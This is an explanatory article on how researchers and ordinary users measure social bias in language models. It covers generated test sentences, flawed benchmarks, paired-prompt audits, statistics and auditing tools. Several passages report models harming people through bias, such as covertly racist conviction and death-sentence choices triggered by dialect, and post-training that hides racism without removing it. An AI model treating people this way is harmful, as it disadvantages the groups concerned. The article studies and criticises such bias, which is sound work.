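Before BiasTestGPT, researchers mostly got test sentences from fixed templates or paid crowdworkers. A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[group] is [attribute]", which a program fills with every combination of words. Kocielnik and colleagues compared the resulting sentences.

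| Source | Writer | Average length in words | Different tokens in 200 sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed templates | Researchers | 3.5 | 262 |
| StereoSet | Crowdworkers | 8.0 | 604 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Crowdworkers | 13.1 | 977 |
| BiasTestGPT | ChatGPT | 15.9 | 1,103 |

Templates are easy to write and keep everything constant except the words under test, but the results depend heavily on the constant part. In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded templates from earlier research without changing their meaning, and ran both versions on the language model RoBERTa. Changing only the verb could reverse the direction of the measured bias. With "[person] is [trait]", the model associated 21.7% of positive traits more strongly with men than with women. Changing "is" to "was" raised the figure to 66.5%, and changing it to "can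 be described as" lowered it to 6.1%.

Results on the other tasks changed less dramatically but were still unstable. Seshadri and colleagues tested whether a program that judges the emotional tone of a sentence treated men and women differently. Of 40 reworded templates, 13 led to a different conclusion from the original. A significant difference disappeared in nine of these, appeared in three, and reversed direction in one.

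Crowdworkers write more varied sentences. StereoSet has 16,995 items about gender, race, religion and profession. For each one, a crowdworker in the United States wrote a stereotype, a contrasting statement and an irrelevant one, and Nadeem and colleagues kept the item only if at least three of five other workers agreed on which was which. CrowS-Pairs has 1,508 pairs covering nine kinds of bias, including age, disability and physical appearance. Its writers changed only the group in each sentence, whereas StereoSet's writers kept the group and changed what was attributed to it. Nangia and colleagues collected 2,000 pairs, also had workers check them, and removed about a quarter.

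These checks missed many faulty items. In *Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon*, Blodgett, Lopez and colleagues (2021) examined random samples of 100 items and found that only 3% of the CrowS-Pairs items were free of problems, along with 6% of StereoSet's single-sentence items and 0% of its two-sentence items. Their standard was strict and counted even typing errors as problems, but when they ignored such basic faults, the figures rose only to 7%, 10% and 9% respectively.

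"Stereotyping Norwegian Salmon" takes its title from a StereoSet item, supposedly about race, in which a remark about liking Norwegian salmon is followed by a choice between two sentences about an exchange student. A CrowS-Pairs item contrasts a Scottish racehorse with an American one. Another describes a man as either poor or rich, "so he had very little money". Any competent model will give the poor version a higher probability because the rich one makes no sense, but this will be scored as a stereotype.

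The crowdworkers had agreed that a stereotype was present, but this does not establish that comparing the two sentences would measure it. Nangia and colleagues seem to have accepted the criticism, as they added a notice to the *CrowS-Pairs* repository that the data may not be a good indicator of social bias in language models. Researchers still use these sets. For example, *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* (2026) scores models on StereoSet by counting the answers they choose.

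Generated text avoids some of these problems. It is cheap to produce, a user can request it for a bias no dataset covers, and because the sentences vary, the result depends less on a single verb. However, the 19.1% fault rate in BiasTestGPT's sentences can't be compared with Blodgett's figures. Kocielnik and colleagues mainly checked whether a sentence made the requested connection, while Blodgett and colleagues also asked whether the pair captured a meaningful and harmful stereotype. With BiasTestGPT, the user who writes the lists has to make that second judgement.

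### How far the score depends on the sentences

Kocielnik and colleagues tested ten models on 15 biases, once with templates and once with generated sentences. If both methods measured the same thing, a bias that scored high on one should also score high on the other. The correlation across biases was only 0.39, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. With 15 biases, two unrelated methods would produce a correlation at least this far from zero about 15% of the time. The correlation across the ten models was 0.45, which is no stronger evidence that the methods agree.

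The disagreement is visible in individual sentences. The medium-sized version of GPT-2 favoured "woman" over "man" in the templates "[group] likes math" and "[group] is interested in math", but favoured "man" in "[group] like math", which is ungrammatical with either word. It also favoured "man" in three of four generated sentences on the same subject.

Scores from generated sentences were 3.1% higher on average, 5.5% higher for gender biases and 6.3% higher for biases that combine race and gender. Kocielnik and colleagues conclude that their method is better at detecting bias. It may be, since an association has more chances to appear in natural sentences. But nobody knows the true amount of bias in these models, so a higher score isn't necessarily more accurate. The better argument for generated sentences is that they resemble the text people actually write.

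There is also some evidence that the results are stable. When Kocielnik and colleagues had older models write the sentences instead of ChatGPT, the gender biases appeared again, though biases combining race and gender were less pronounced. A user can make a similar check without any statistics by generating a second batch of sentences and seeing whether the score stays about the same. Replacing a few words in the lists is another useful check, because bias measurements depend heavily on such lists, as Antoniak and Mimno show in work cited by Seshadri and colleagues.

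### Whether the scores predict behaviour

A stereotype score compares the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences, but people usually ask chatbots for other things, such as writing a reference or ranking applicants. The score is useful to them mainly if it predicts how the model behaves in those tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues acknowledge that it may not, and suggest using the tool as a first filter rather than as the only measure of bias.

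Studies disagree on whether bias inside a model correlates with bias in the tasks it performs. In the best-known negative study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared the two in hundreds of models and found no correlation that held across settings. *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making* (2025) points out that this early research mostly concerned an older technology, which gives each word one fixed list of numbers. It also cites later studies that found weak links in some language models and stronger ones in others, for example when models summarise text.

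*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tests the associations current models make with surnames separately from the decisions they make about people. It uses Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, first divided 100 points between universities or schools of different prestige for a person with a given surname. Seven of the eight gave significantly more points to high-status outcomes for elite surnames than for common ones, with a gap of 62 points for Gemini. The same models then scored applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid who had identical qualifications but different surnames.

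The surnames made almost no difference to these decisions. In five models the effect was negligible by a standard set in advance, and the other three showed no consistent advantage for elite names. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and favouritism was 0.20, which is indistinguishable from zero with so few models. There was hardly any favouritism for the associations to predict. The study therefore shows that a model can hold a strong association without acting on it when it has clear evidence about each applicant. The results might differ for vaguer requests. Abdullah X also measured association by asking the models for points, not by comparing sentence probabilities, so the result is only indirect evidence about the stereotype score.

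The hiring experiment by Wang, Shen and Thaler, in which models favoured women, is another reason for caution. However, *Bias after Prompting* (2025) found that a model's built-in associations between gender and occupation do carry over when a user prompts it. That study used the same kind of task before and after prompting, asking the model to decide whom a pronoun refers to. Perhaps a bias score predicts behaviour well only when the test closely resembles the use. If so, someone worried about bias in job references would learn more from testing the model on that task.

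Replacing the stereotype score with another popular benchmark would not necessarily help. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks to see whether tests that claim to measure the same thing rank the models in the same order. Safety benchmarks, which include tests of bias, often agreed only weakly. Some of the tests may be faulty, or "bias" may cover several different things. Models' rankings on BBQ, a widely used set of questions about social groups, were closer to their rankings on reasoning tests than on other bias tests, at least when BBQ is scored by accuracy. Desai and colleagues note that this score is often the only bias result companies report for a new commercial model. A company could improve it by making the model better at reasoning.

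Some measures of bias conflict with each other. In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (2025), models that looked more biased on one measure of the difference in accuracy between groups tended to look less biased on another measure of unfair behaviour, with a correlation of −0.83 between the two. *BiAxisBias* (2026) investigates one source of such conflicts by keeping the stereotype fixed while varying how the test presents it. A user who reports a score should at least say which sentences and which measure produced it.

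### Which models a user can test

BiasTestGPT cannot test ChatGPT, even though ChatGPT writes its test sentences. The tool needs the probability that a model assigns to a sentence it did not write, and a chatbot's web page shows only the chatbot's replies. Kocielnik and colleagues tested models such as BERT, GPT-2 and LLaMA-7B, which are far less capable than the models people use now. They considered adding a test for closed chatbots but had not built one. People usually test closed chatbots with paired prompts instead.

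The method works in principle on newer open-weight models, because anyone who runs one can read its probabilities directly. The obstacle is size. The open models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters. At the common precision of two bytes per parameter, a 7-billion-parameter model takes up 14 gigabytes of memory, which fits on a good graphics card. The largest model would need about 1,370 gigabytes, well beyond any home computer.

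Compressing each parameter to half a byte cuts these figures to a quarter, but compression can change a model's answers. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Language Models* examines this problem. Someone who tests a compressed copy at home may not be testing the same model that a company runs on its servers. The web tool spares users the installation, but someone still has to provide enough memory to run the model.

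### Displaying the results

BiasTestGPT shows its results at three levels. The stereotype score for the whole model is at the top, with separate scores for the attribute words below it. At the bottom, each test sentence has a small box, coloured by which group's version was more probable. Hovering over a box shows the sentence, with the more probable version first.

The overall score needs an explanation beside it. Some of the eight people who tried the tool were unsure whether a perfectly fair model would score 0% or 50%. A reader who expects 0% will mistake the neutral score of 50% for a serious bias.

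It is easiest to read too much into the scores for single words. The ready-made test of gender and occupation has 800 sentences for 40 occupations, or 20 for each, as in the worked example above. Even with a completely neutral model, chance alone would give four or five of the 40 occupations a score of 70% or more, or 30% or less, so anyone looking for a striking result would find one. Showing the number of pairs and a margin of error next to each score would help.

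Reading the individual sentences is the best way to catch a faulty test. Users can see without statistics that a sentence about a drama queen does not belong in a test about the arts. But reading can also mislead them if they remember the most offensive sentence and forget the other results, so the sentences are most useful alongside the totals.

Researchers know little about which display readers want. Di Bonaventura, Nwachukwu and Stoica (2025), in *Wanted*, asked 19 AI practitioners, 18 of them women, how they would like to learn about gender bias in a language model. Participants could give more than one answer. Eight mentioned some form of visualisation, seven mentioned benchmark scores and three wanted explanations. Fewer suggested warnings or statistics about the training data. The question had offered benchmark scores and pictures of biased examples as suggestions, which probably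 helped make them the most common answers.

The same practitioners had clearer views about what to measure. Twelve wanted tests of both a model's internal associations and its behaviour, six wanted behaviour only, and one wanted internal associations only. A stereotype score alone would have satisfied almost none of them. However, they worked in computing and had just attended a workshop on the subject, though most rated themselves as beginners with language models. Di Bonaventura and colleagues did not show them any finished displays, so the study records what they said they wanted, not what they understood or used.

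An experiment on loan decisions comes closer to showing what people act on, though it did not involve language models. In *Eliciting Fairness via Micro-Ethics Embedded Interfaces for Machine Learning Workflows*, Li and Toxtli-Hernández (2026) gave non-experts ten minutes to build a program that predicts which mortgage applications succeed. Participants ticked boxes to choose the information the program would use, such as income, race or gender. Half saw only how accurate their program was. The others also got a one-line caution whenever they ticked race, ethnicity or gender, and afterwards saw a simple bar chart comparing the program's results for different groups.

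The 17 people who saw the caution and the chart used an average of 1.12 of the three sensitive attributes, compared with 2.35 for the 17 who did not. Their programs were also fairer by the researchers' measure, the largest difference between groups in the share of successful applicants whom the program correctly identified. That difference was 0.047 with the additions and 0.142 without them. Ratings of the tool's usability did not differ significantly. Li and Toxtli-Hernández had excluded 14 of their original 48 participants for inattention or not following instructions, so the result needs repeating with a larger group. It is also impossible to tell whether the chart had any effect beyond the caution's, because everyone in the treatment group saw both.

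The participants could respond to what they saw by unticking a box. Someone who learns from BiasTestGPT that a model links men with science doesn't have that option, and can only choose another model, watch for the bias in the model's answers, or report it. The tool shows results for one model at a time, which makes it less useful for choosing a model. Its first users asked for a side-by-side comparison, among other features.

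## Testing a chatbot through its answers

Users cannot see the word probabilities used to calculate a stereotype score for a closed chatbot, but they can still test it with paired prompts, which can be requests that people make in ordinary life. The main difficulty is that the test requires many answers.

### From a suspicion to a comparison

Suppose a user suspects that a chatbot gives men and women different career advice. The test could run as follows.

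1. Write a request with a gap for the name, such as "[Name] has worked on a hotel reception desk for six years and wants a change. Suggest one job."
2. Decide what to count before seeing any answers. Here it is whether the suggested job involves leading other people.
3. Fill the gap with "Daniel" in one version and "Emma" in the other, and change nothing else.
4. Send each version many times, starting a new conversation each time, because earlier messages in a conversation influence later answers.
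5. Sort every answer into "leadership job" or "other job".
6. Compare the share of leadership jobs for the two names.

The request should leave the chatbot some room to choose. *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles* (2026) audited the negotiation advice that models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta give, and deliberately supplied little information about each candidate for this reason. If the prompt included a full CV, the answers might depend on the CV alone. Similarly, the models in the study of Chilean surnames showed hardly any favouritism between applicants with identical qualifications. A bias that appears only in vague requests still matters, because many people ask chatbots vague questions.

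Names can suggest more than one trait, so a gap between the answers for Daniel and Fatima might be due to ethnicity or religion rather than gender. The negotiation audit used several male and several female names, all stereotypically white, so that race stayed constant and no single unusual name could skew the result. However, its findings may not hold for women with other names. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites an earlier audit, using 42 prompt templates, in which names associated with Black women received the least advantageous advice.

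Answers are easy to sort when each one names a job, but harder when they are reference letters, which may differ in tone or in what they leave out. One method, used in *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), is to have people read two answers together and grade the difference from no bias to severe bias. An answer that openly acknowledged a stereotype and explained it got a milder grade than one that only repeated it. The researchers used these human grades to check an AI judge. A user could do the same on a small scale by having a second model sort several hundred answers, then sorting fifty of them by hand to see how often the model's sorting matches their own.

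The person sorting the answers should not see the names. In *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 500 American adults pairs of cases in which AI agents playing members of different groups had made different choices. The participants decided which case in each pair deserved a review for bias, and many of them considered whether the difference seemed true of the groups. In one case, agents playing women were more likely than agents playing men to set off an outdoor siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this made women look fearful, while another found it realistic. Similarly, a person who expects Emma to prefer a supporting role may let that expectation influence whether they count "office coordinator" as leadership.

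*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* describes a study by Vohra and Ravikiran that tested models on job applications, loans and medical triage, using applications that differed only by name. Whether the model rated or ranked the applicants affected the results about as much as the demographic differences did. A user should therefore copy the form of the real task. If a manager asks a chatbot to rank ten applicants, a user who tests it by asking it to rate them one by one will learn little about bias in the ranking.

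### Tools that send the prompts

Sending hundreds of prompts by hand is tedious, and several tools now do it for people who cannot write code. In ChainForge, a free program that runs in a browser, the user draws the experiment as a set of connected boxes. One box holds the request with a gap for a name, another holds the list of names, and a third sends every combination to the chosen models a set number of times. Other boxes sort the answers, by searching for particular words or using another language model, and plot the totals. ChainForge is a general tool for comparing prompts, so the user has to know how to design a bias test.

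Auditomatic's *Audit-O-Matic, a no-code web app for auditing Large Language Models* presents a similar tool with bias audits as one of its main uses. The user writes a template with blanks and runs it on several models. The requests go straight from the user's browser to the model's provider, so the tool's makers never see the data. AIRA's *MLA-BiTe* gives more help with the content of the test by guiding non-technical users in writing structured prompts about gender, ethnicity, age, politics and religion, in English, French, German, Spanish or Luxembourgish.

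Other recent interfaces show answers side by side for people to read. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) presents a web application that displays two models' answers, runs an automatic bias detector on each and charts the results. Gazzetta's *Meet AIdas, our prototype AI bias training tool* describes a prototype that compares answers to make their distortions visible to people in their own context. These displays help people choose between models but are less suited to finding differences between groups. If a chatbot suggests "hotel manager" for Daniel and "travel agent" for Emma, neither answer contains anything a bias detector would flag.

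Free conversation with a chatbot is similarly limited because each person asks different things. *How Probing for Problems and Bias Affects Perceptions of AI Chatbot Trustworthiness* (Tolsdorf, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports on 551 conversations that 254 people in the United States held with a chatbot, using a tool that let them flag problematic or unfair answers. Such open-ended probing can turn up something worth testing, but it cannot show how often a problem occurs or whether it affects one group more than another.

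Tools such as ChainForge and Audit-O-Matic reach a model through its provider's programming interface, so the user usually needs an account and pays for each request. The model may also answer differently through this interface than on the company's own website, where the company can add hidden instructions, web search or a memory of earlier conversations. A user who wants to test the website's answers needs to repeat at least part of the test there by hand.

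### How many answers are enough

Suppose the chatbot really does suggest a leadership job in 60% of the requests about Daniel and 50% of those about Emma. With n answers per name, the standard error of the measured gap, which is the typical size of its random error, is

standard error = √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ n]

where p₁ and p₂ are the two true rates. For ten answers per name this comes to 0.22, or 22 percentage points, more than twice the gap itself. In about a quarter of such tests, Emma would get more leadership jobs than Daniel, and the user would conclude that the bias runs the other way.

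To plan a test, the user has to choose two error rates. By convention, a test should raise a false alarm in only 5% of cases where no gap exists, and should detect a real gap of the expected size 80% of the time. The number of answers needed for each name is then approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. For rates of 60% and 50%, n is about 385 per group, or 770 answers in all. Halving the gap between the rates roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the gap is squared in the formula.

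| True rates for the two names | Answers needed per name |
|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | 1,562 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 |
| 70% and 50% | 91 |
| 80% and 50% | 36 |

A patient person could collect 36 answers per name in an afternoon without any special tool, which is enough to detect large biases. Detecting smaller ones takes more answers, and so requires software or help from other people.

If 39 people each collected ten answers per name, they would have 390 answers per name in total. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, 2026) studies how such a group should combine its results. It simulates 20 auditors who each use a different set of online comments to test whether a model flags comments about two groups at different rates. The measured gap can range from −1 to 1. The middle 90% of the auditors' gaps spanned 0.14 when their sets were alike and 1.81 when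 the sets differed greatly. With the very different sets, many auditors found a gap in the wrong direction.

Averaging those gaps does not solve the problem. Biswas and colleagues instead add up the raw counts before calculating anything:

gap = (Σaᵢ ÷ ΣAᵢ) − (Σbᵢ ÷ ΣBᵢ)

Aᵢ is the number of queries that auditor i sent about group A, and aᵢ is the number of those that got the outcome in question. Bᵢ and bᵢ are the same counts for group B. Users who agree on one set of paired prompts avoid most of the difficulty, because everyone asks the same thing equally often about each group. They still have to trust one another, since in the simulation two dishonest participants joining 20 honest ones could shift the combined gap from −0.23 into the range that counted as fair. Biswas and colleagues propose collecting the counts over several rounds and giving less weight to anyone whose new figures do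 not fit their earlier ones. This defence assumes that an organiser has approved every participant, so it would not protect an open web form that one person could fill in fifty times.

Collecting more answers to the same prompt also makes the result more precise, but only for that prompt, and the hotel receptionist might be an odd case. A user can learn more about the chatbot's career advice from ten answers per name to each of 39 different requests, about nurses, drivers, accountants and so on, than from 390 answers per name to a single request. Repetition adds little if the user has turned off the randomness in a model's answers, as some programming interfaces allow, because the model may then return nearly the same text every time.

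### False alarms and clean results

A user who finds no gap between Daniel and Emma will naturally try other names, other jobs and other groups. Each comparison at the 5% level brings another chance of a false alarm. With 20 independent comparisons of a completely unbiased chatbot, the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

If a user runs 20 comparisons and reports only the one that showed a significant difference, readers cannot tell whether that difference is real or due to chance. The usual correction is to divide the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons, which gives 0.25% for each. Detecting a gap between 60% and 50% then takes about 730 answers per name instead of 385. The user can often collect fewer answers by using the 20 comparisons only to find the most striking one, then testing that one again with new answers.

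Professional audits can also find differences by chance when they make many comparisons. Vohra and Ravikiran published their plan in advance, with 36 comparisons between groups, and none remained significant after correction. Without a correction, even unbiased models would have had about an 84% chance of producing at least one significant result. Other name-based audits have found clear differences, including a study of hiring and salary recommendations with 750,000 prompts that *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* cites. Whether names affect a model's answers seems to depend a good deal on the task and the wording.

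Alexander and colleagues deliberately searched for bias to find the cases they showed to their participants. They had GPT-5.4 play people of different races, genders or political views, with 20 people per group. In each role, the model chose between two reasonable actions in an everyday situation, such as giving a feverish child medicine or calling a nurse. The researchers tried 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group. When a situation produced no significant difference, they could have the model write a new one, up to three times. This produced 506 cases with significant differences, and the researchers did not adjust for the repeated attempts.

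Four attempts at the 5% level carry a 19% chance of a false alarm even if the model is unbiased, so chance could account for about 150 of the 506 cases. Most of the others are probably real, but the significance tests do not show which ones. Alexander and colleagues say their collection cannot show how common such bias is. The collection works well as a list of suspected biases for others to test.

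A result that shows no bias is as easy to misread as a striking one. Suppose a user tries a prompt 20 times and gets no biased answers. If the true rate of biased answers is r, the chance of this happening in 20 independent tries is (1 − r)²⁰. That chance falls to 5% only when r reaches about 14%, so a chatbot that gives a biased answer one time in eight could still pass. Dividing three by the number of tries gives a quick estimate of this limit, which is 15% for 20 tries and 1% for 300.

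*Bias-Aware AI Chatbot for Engineering Advising at the University of Maryland* (2025) reports a bias rate of 0% across 75 prompts and calls this a significant achievement. Even if the test caught every biased answer, this result would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. The test searched the answers for set patterns of text, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have missed subtle bias. They had also instructed the chatbot to avoid words such as "typically" and "usually" when discussing demographic groups. If the search patterns included similar phrases, the test may mostly have measured whether the chatbot followed that instruction. A search for stereotyped phrases also cannot detect when two students get different advice in equally polite words.

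### Choosing the most informative questions

Most queries in a random sample add little to what an auditor already knows. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Me If You Can*, describe Bounded Active Fairness Auditing, or BAFA, a method that picks the queries likely to add the most. It applies to models that give each text a numerical score, such as how toxic a comment is. BAFA estimates whether the scores are equally good for two groups:

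ΔAUC = AUC(group 1) − AUC(group 2)

AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen toxic comment than to a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and one that guesses at random has an AUC of 0.5. If the AUC is 0.90 for comments about men and 0.80 for comments about women, ΔAUC is the difference between the two, 0.10.

BAFA starts by getting the audited model's scores for a small, balanced sample of texts. It then trains two small stand-in models that roughly reproduce those scores, one with the largest possible gap between the groups and the other with the smallest. The two gaps form a range that should contain the true gap. BAFA next finds the texts that the stand-ins score most differently, gets the audited model's scores for them, and retrains the stand-ins with the new scores included. The range narrows with each round, and the audit stops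 when it is narrow enough.

Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on a toxicity detector to which they had added a bias, and on GPT-4.1-mini, used to infer people's occupations from short biographies. They compared BAFA with stratified sampling, which draws texts at random in fixed proportions from each category.

| Audited model | Allowed error in ΔAUC | Queries with BAFA | Queries with stratified sampling |
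|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity detector | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| Toxicity detector | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The most impressive reduction, from 5,956 queries to 144, comes from the artificial case, where the planted gap was large (about 0.14). With GPT-4.1-mini, the true gap was only between 0.02 and 0.045, so an error of 0.02 could be almost as large as the gap. In this second case, BAFA was less accurate than simple sampling for the first 100 to 120 queries, so a user limited to 50 questions would have done better choosing them at random.

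An ordinary user could not run BAFA. It needs a large pool of texts, each labelled with the correct answer and the group it concerns. Hartmann and colleagues used about 50,000 texts in each test. BAFA also needs numerical scores, whereas chatbots normally reply in prose. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini state its confidence from 0 to 100, but a job reference has no correct answer to compare a score with. The repeated training also takes a lot of time on graphics processors, which they acknowledge conflicts with their aim of helping auditors who have few resources.

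Hartmann and colleagues describe BAFA as a research prototype and sketch what a usable version would require. An auditor would choose a measure, upload or change a dataset and send queries by clicking or dragging. The screen would show how uncertain the result is, and the tool would make the query budget easy to manage. They prefer reporting a range to declaring that a model has passed or failed, and suggest that an auditor should find a violation only if the whole range lies beyond the legal limit.

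Tools for paired prompts could adopt this kind of display now, without any stand-in models. Suppose a user has 40 answers for each name, and 26 of Daniel's and 20 of Emma's include leadership jobs. The screen could show a gap of 15 points, a 95% range from −6 to 36, and the number of answers left in the budget. At the same rates, 400 answers per name would narrow the range to between 8 and 22. People may watch the range and stop as soon as it excludes zero. Repeated checking makes it more likely that this will happen by chance, so the user should fix the number of answers beforehand and the tool should withhold the verdict until all of them are in.

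### Bias that polite answers conceal

After post-training, a chatbot will probably give a respectful answer to a user who asks what it thinks of Black people. That answer is weak evidence about how the chatbot treats someone who merely sounds Black.

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues tested language models for dialect bias by adapting a technique from linguistics in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave the models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer, without mentioning race. One text began "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and the standard version began "I am so happy".

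Researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was a text by the defendant, the models preferred to convict in 68.7% of cases when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. When the defendant was guilty of first-degree murder, the models chose death over life in prison in 27.7% of cases for African American English and 22.8% for standard English. When the researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 openly about African Americans, the traits the models most strongly associated with them were all positive, but those they most strongly associated with the dialect were all negative.

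A comparison of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 suggests why. Only GPT-3.5 had been trained with human feedback. Its open stereotypes were much more favourable than GPT-3's, but those triggered by dialect were almost the same. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hides racism without removing it. Two models are a narrow basis for a general claim, but the other models showed the same contrast between open and hidden attitudes.

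No court decides a case on one social media post, so the trials do not predict real verdicts. The researchers also mostly measured word probabilities, which users of a closed chatbot cannot see. A user who has only text answers would need about 800 for each dialect to detect a difference as large as the one in convictions.

Later studies have found similar bias in newer models. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-V3 and a small version of GPT-4 rate tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version with the same meaning. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they rated the standard versions better on nearly every trait, though the differences were mostly small to moderate.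 Ordinary users could copy this test because it relies on visible answers.

The bias grew when the models were given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger. The increase was not consistent in other versions of Llama, so it may not be general. Still, a test that presents one text at a time can understate the bias that appears when someone asks a chatbot to choose between two cover letters. Kondapally and colleagues also found that naming the dialects often increased the bias in side-by-side comparisons, which conflicts with the idea that developers have at least solved the problem of overt bias. Some of the largest differences were in ratings of how articulate the tweets were, which is partly a judgement about spelling and grammar, but lower ratings for intelligence are harder to excuse on those grounds.

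People who can only read a chatbot's answers may be unable to detect some dialect bias. Abdullah and Orji (2026), in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions*, measured the probabilities that ten open-weight models assigned to words describing a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. All ten associated African American English and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative words than standard American English. Nigerian Standard English did better than American English for tenants, but worse as the relationship became closer. A landlord reading the models' replies would not see these associations. Abdullah and Orji did not study actual decisions, and the associations might have little effect on those decisions.

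A user's bias test is more complete if it signals the group in more than one way. Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, collected over 24,000 answers from two open-weight models and found that the models responded differently when users stated their identity than when they implied it through dialect. A test using only one kind of signal would have missed part of this pattern. Users who speak a dialect have an advantage because they can write both versions of a request naturally. Haq and Saldías wrote their dialect prompts with a language model's help, and Abdullah and Orji had one produce their Nigerian sentences. An outsider's imitation can easily become a caricature, and the test then measures how a model reacts to the caricature instead of the dialect.

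### Other versions and other users

Even a careful test describes one chatbot at one time under particular conditions. Hofmann and colleagues used several wordings of each question because small changes can affect a model's predictions unpredictably. Companies also replace their models, sometimes without changing the name on the web page. A user should save the exact prompts, the date, the model's name, the settings and every answer, including unremarkable ones. With that record, anyone can repeat the test after an update and see whether the gap has changed.

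Personalisation makes bias harder to test for. Many chatbots now remember earlier conversations and adapt to the user, but most audits test a model with no memory of anyone, and tools that use a programming interface normally do the same. Cha (2026), in *Identifying Harm in Personalized, Generative AI Systems Requires User-Centered Auditing*, argues that such tests can miss harms that develop as a system adapts to its user. Cha cites a study in which GPT was more likely to recommend the film *Black Panther* to people with names associated with Black Americans, and *Little Women* to people with women's names. Neither recommendation is offensive by itself, but someone who gets many like them is receiving suggestions based on a stereotype rather than on their own tastes.

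Cha also objects to treating a group as if all its members experienced harm the same way. Two people from the same background can read the same answer differently, and one person's view can change. Someone who at first enjoys suggestions for food from their own culture may later find them reductive. A paired-prompt test that counts "stereotyped" answers applies one definition, fixed in advance, to everyone. This is necessary for a fair count, but it can leave out harms that only some people recognise.

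The paper sets out a position and reports no experiment, so it does not show how often personalisation causes harm or how much memoryless tests miss. It proposes that users be able to mark a harmful answer during a conversation, explain the problem if they wish, and see how others have described similar experiences. Cha wants these signals to influence the system's later answers without waiting for a developer to act on a report.

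Such marks would record how people experienced their own answers, but they would not reveal unequal treatment. If a chatbot steers someone towards lower-paid jobs, that person sees only ordinary career advice and does not know what others were told. To find unequal treatment, users with different histories have to send the same request from their own accounts and compare the answers. A single user can run the same paired prompts with the chatbot's memory on and then off, but this covers only one person's history. Comparing accounts properly requires knowing something about who each user is and what they have told the chatbot, which some will have good reasons not to share.

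## Predicting one person's judgements across thousands of outputs

Anyone can count how often a chatbot suggests a leadership job, but people disagree about whether a joke about an ethnic group is toxic. To show that a system regularly misjudges such jokes, a user has to compare its judgements with their own on thousands of examples. Judging 5,000 examples at ten seconds each would take about 14 hours.

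After a person rates about 20 comments, IndieLabel, the auditing tool from Michelle Lam's team at Stanford, predicts their judgements of the rest and shows where these differ from the system's (Lam, Gordon and colleagues, 2022, *End-User Audits*). The team tested it on Perspective API, a service run by Google's Jigsaw unit that scores comments for toxicity. According to Stanford HAI, publishers such as The New York Times and El País use the scores to send comments to a human moderator, label them or reject them automatically.

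### How the prediction works

The user first rates a small set of comments from 0 ("not at all toxic") to 4 ("extremely toxic"). The public version of the tool picks 20 comments from across the whole range of Perspective's scores. Eight of them come from the middle, near the threshold that separates toxic from non-toxic.

The tool then uses *collaborative filtering*, a method best known for recommending films. It uses patterns in many people's ratings to estimate what one person would think of something they have not rated. IndieLabel learns these patterns from annotators, people who had already rated the comments to produce training data. It needs each annotator's individual ratings because an average would hide disagreements between annotators.

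The code of the public version, *indie-label*, relies on a standard routine from Surprise, a free software library. The library's documentation, Surprise's *Matrix Factorization-based algorithms*, gives the formula:

predicted rating = μ + bᵤ + bᵢ + qᵢ · pᵤ

Here μ is the average of all ratings. The user's offset, bᵤ, is how much more harshly this person rates than others do, and the comment's offset, bᵢ, is how much more toxic people generally find this comment than the average one. The last term covers individual taste by multiplying each number in a list describing the comment, qᵢ, by the matching number in a list describing the user, pᵤ, and adding up the results. The routine calculates all these numbers from the ratings alone, without using the comments' text.

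In a toy example, three annotators have rated four comments:

| Annotator | Direct insult | Reclaimed slur | Veiled hate | Mild swearing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Chloe | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

The average rating is 2, and all three annotators are equally harsh overall, so their offsets are 0. The comments' offsets are 1, 0, 0 and −1. One number for each person, p, and one for each comment, q, account for the remaining differences. Ana's p is 1, Ben's is −1 and Chloe's is 0. The slur's q is −1, the veiled hate's is 1, and the other two comments have a q of 0.

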